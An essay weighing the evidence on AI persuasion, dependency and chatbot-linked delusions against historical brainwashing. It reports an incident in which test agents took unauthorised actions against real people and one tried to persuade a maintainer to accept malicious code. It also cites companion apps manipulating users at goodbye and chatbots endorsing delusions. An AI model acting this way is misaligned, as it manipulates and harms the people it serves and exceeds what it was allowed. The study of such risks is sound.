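The evidence on AI persuasion is much better than the evidence on brainwashing was, because researchers can randomly assign people to talk to an AI but could not randomly assign them to a prison camp. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants. Strong evidence shows that AI can change opinions in a short conversation, so nobody can dismiss the danger as imaginary. But better measurement doesn't make the danger larger, and randomized experiments have also shown most of the effect fading.

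AI also keeps improving, whereas the interrogators in Korea used methods similar to those of the tsar's police. This raises the risk, and there is fairly good evidence that newer models are more persuasive in short conversations. Linch forecasts that AI is reasonably likely to become much more persuasive than the best humans in the near future. One kind of improvement may have a limit, because AI seems to beat champion debaters by making more claims in a few minutes, and people can read only so fast.

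A third difference is scale. Reforming one Westerner in a Chinese prison took a whole cell of people, whereas a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users every week. This raises the risk, since even a tiny effect on each user could add up. There is strong evidence that AI reaches this many people, but the evidence about how it affects each of them is weak.

People also choose to use AI, whereas prisoners had to attend the lectures. This probably raises the risk, though the evidence is weak. People don't necessarily trust what they choose to use. According to Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), four in five people aged 18 to 24 in the UK have interacted with an AI companion, but only one in four trusts theirs "completely" or "quite a bit". In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an assistant's hints about a basic income had nearly three times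 as much effect on users who trusted it as on others, but both effects were tiny and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Finally, unlike an interrogation method, an AI system might have aims. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which AI agents had internet access and some of their safety filters were off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI also says a model tried to persuade an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code, apparently in the same incident.

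The model was trying to solve the problem AISI had set it. The incident is therefore good evidence that, to finish a task, an AI may manipulate people without permission, but weak evidence that AI systems have lasting aims of their own. If they do have such aims, this could be the most serious of the five differences, because such an AI might need to persuade only a few people.

### A month with a friendly AI

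Hearing only one side for months misled some prisoners in China. Experiments with one short conversation can't show whether hearing only one side from an AI for that long would mislead people too.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied a longer period. The researchers, most of them at Oxford or AISI, had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted a model's internal workings to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to so warm that it claimed to have had experiences of its own, and randomly assigned each participant to one.

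At first, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But participants with warm versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and were more inclined to look for AI companionship in future. The warm versions had no measurable effect on people's emotional health or social lives.

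Kirk and colleagues classed 23 per cent of participants as showing signs of dependency, because over the month they came to want the AI more but like it less. About 25 per cent would have fallen into this group if everyone's liking and wanting had drifted up or down at random, so the comparison between versions of the AI is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about personal matters, it was about one more in every 11.

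After a month, people who had used the warm versions were also about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious than people who had used cold ones. A separate group who had only one conversation showed no detectable effect. This suggests that repeated contact can change a belief when a single conversation doesn't. But the belief was about AI itself, and a friendly manner may have much less effect on what people think about other subjects, such as taxes.

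Some psychologists think "attachment" is too strong a word for these bonds. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and others examined 12 studies. In psychology, a person attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them when upset, feels more confident exploring the world because of the bond, and suffers when they are apart. The review found that the studies did not establish such a bond with AI, or an addiction to it. Kirk and colleagues relied mainly on the last of these signs, sadness at parting. Still, people take advice from many friends and colleagues to whom they are not attached in this sense.

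More importantly, the month-long study did not test whether attachment makes people easier to persuade. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about AISI's research, says that influence accumulates over time and that an AI could use its rapport with someone to persuade them. That is plausible, but in the best direct test so far, which used eight weeks of hints about a basic income, weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect.

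The hints seemed to work best on people whose conversations had given the assistant an opening in the day before the final survey, and less well on those who had given it one at any time in the previous week. The researchers made this comparison afterwards, so it is only suggestive, but the influence seems more likely to wear off than to build up.

### Persuasion nobody asked for

An AI might also influence people over many ordinary conversations without being told to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, starting from questions people had asked on Reddit. When the models had no instruction to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 replies contained at least one of 40 listed persuasion techniques, compared with only 63 per cent of popular human answers to the same questions.

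This is less worrying than it sounds, because the list of techniques includes giving logical reasons, which the models did in 69 per cent of replies. An assistant that explained why a cake had sunk would probably count as persuading. The users were also simulated, so nobody's mind could change. Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that finding a technique in a message doesn't show that the message persuades.

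The results on mental health are more worrying. The models offered encouragement in 53 per cent of replies on that subject, compared with 20 per cent overall. Encouragement is usually kind, but it can harm someone who is describing a delusion.

### Delusions linked to chatbots

Clinicians still know little about these delusions. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) says that what they know comes largely from media stories and case reports. Patients typically have delusions rather than hallucinations or disordered thinking, so some clinicians prefer the term "AI-associated delusions" to "AI psychosis".

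*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan et al., 2026) analysed 185 reports that a support group had collected from people who believed a chatbot had harmed them, or from their relatives and friends. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, most often grandiose ones, and that the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Four relatives or friends described a suicide. Among the reports that gave the length of the person's chatbot use, the median was 12 months.

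Many of the cases with a known start date began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, which could explain the timing. But the support group started collecting reports in August, so recent cases were bound to be common.

The people in this study came forward because they believed a chatbot had done harm, and nobody checked their accounts. Morrin and colleagues say the reports can't show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed, but that count doesn't show how common such harm is either.

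### Can voluntary use resemble captivity?

The captors in Korea controlled their prisoners' food, sleep and company, which a chatbot can't do. But isolation and dependency can be partial, and people can drift into them voluntarily, as some members of new religions did.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, randomly assigning them to stop for either two weeks or one day. Most used AI mainly for practical tasks. Those who gave it up for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group and spent time with more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. The difference in loneliness was small, about a tenth of the typical spread between people, but it remained two weeks after they could use AI again.

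Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers. But the study suggests that even a dull, useful assistant can slightly reduce how much people see one another, without anyone intending it.

Companion apps can also make it harder for users to leave. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes research in which apps used at least one emotionally manipulative tactic in more than 37 per cent of conversations where users said goodbye, and users often stayed longer as a result. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that users of one such app, Replika, expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet.

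A hypothetical widower, Martin, talks to an AI companion every evening. He stops going to the pub quiz because he would rather talk at home, and when he tries to log off early, the companion says it will miss him. After a year he has told it more about his life than his sister knows. If it then starts telling him that his sister is after his money, he may believe it, because he has fewer people to ask and would lose more by doubting it, even though nobody has imprisoned him.

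### What still protects people

Prisoners in China had to wait for their release before they could check what they had heard with friends and newspapers. A chatbot user like Martin can ring his sister or read a newspaper the same evening, or ask a rival chatbot. As Simon points out, persuasion gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject.

People also get bored with warm models. In the month-long study, the warm versions lost much of their appeal, and the warmest was less popular than a moderately warm one. This is only partly reassuring, because companies can aim for moderate warmth, and Kirk and colleagues found that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to it.

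These protections work best for people who have friends and several sources of information, and less well for lonely people. Companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot in the harm reports that Morrin and colleagues studied. The protections also do little for an engineer whose AI misleads her about her company's software, because no newspaper will cover the subject.

### Evidence that would change the estimate

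The table lists findings that should make us more or less concerned.

| Question | Would raise concern | Would lower concern |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI change costly behaviour for long? | People still give more of their own money, or vote differently, six months later | Large studies of newer models find no lasting effect |
| Do effects grow with use? | Opinions move further in the sixth month than in the first | Effects level off or fade while people keep using the AI |
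| Does attachment make people easier to persuade? | A warm AI changes more minds than a cold one making the same case | The two do equally well |
| Does AI isolate people? | Regular users lose touch with friends over a year | Users see friends as often as similar people who don't use AI |
| Do chatbots cause delusions? | New cases are more common among users than among similar non-users | Rates are the same in both groups |
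| Does AI persuade people for its own ends? | A model manipulates people towards a goal that nobody gave it | Models given many chances to do so don't |

The evidence so far on behaviour that requires some sacrifice is mildly reassuring, since Hackenburg and colleagues did not detect a lasting effect on small donations. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that moral judgements were still changed after about two weeks, but it followed only 47 people and did not test real decisions.

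Extending the month-long study could answer the question about attachment fairly cheaply. After four weeks, the warm and cold versions would each argue for the same policy in the same words, and researchers would ask participants for their views on it that day and again six months later. If the warm version changed many more minds and the difference lasted, the failure of brainwashing in Korea would be much less reassuring.
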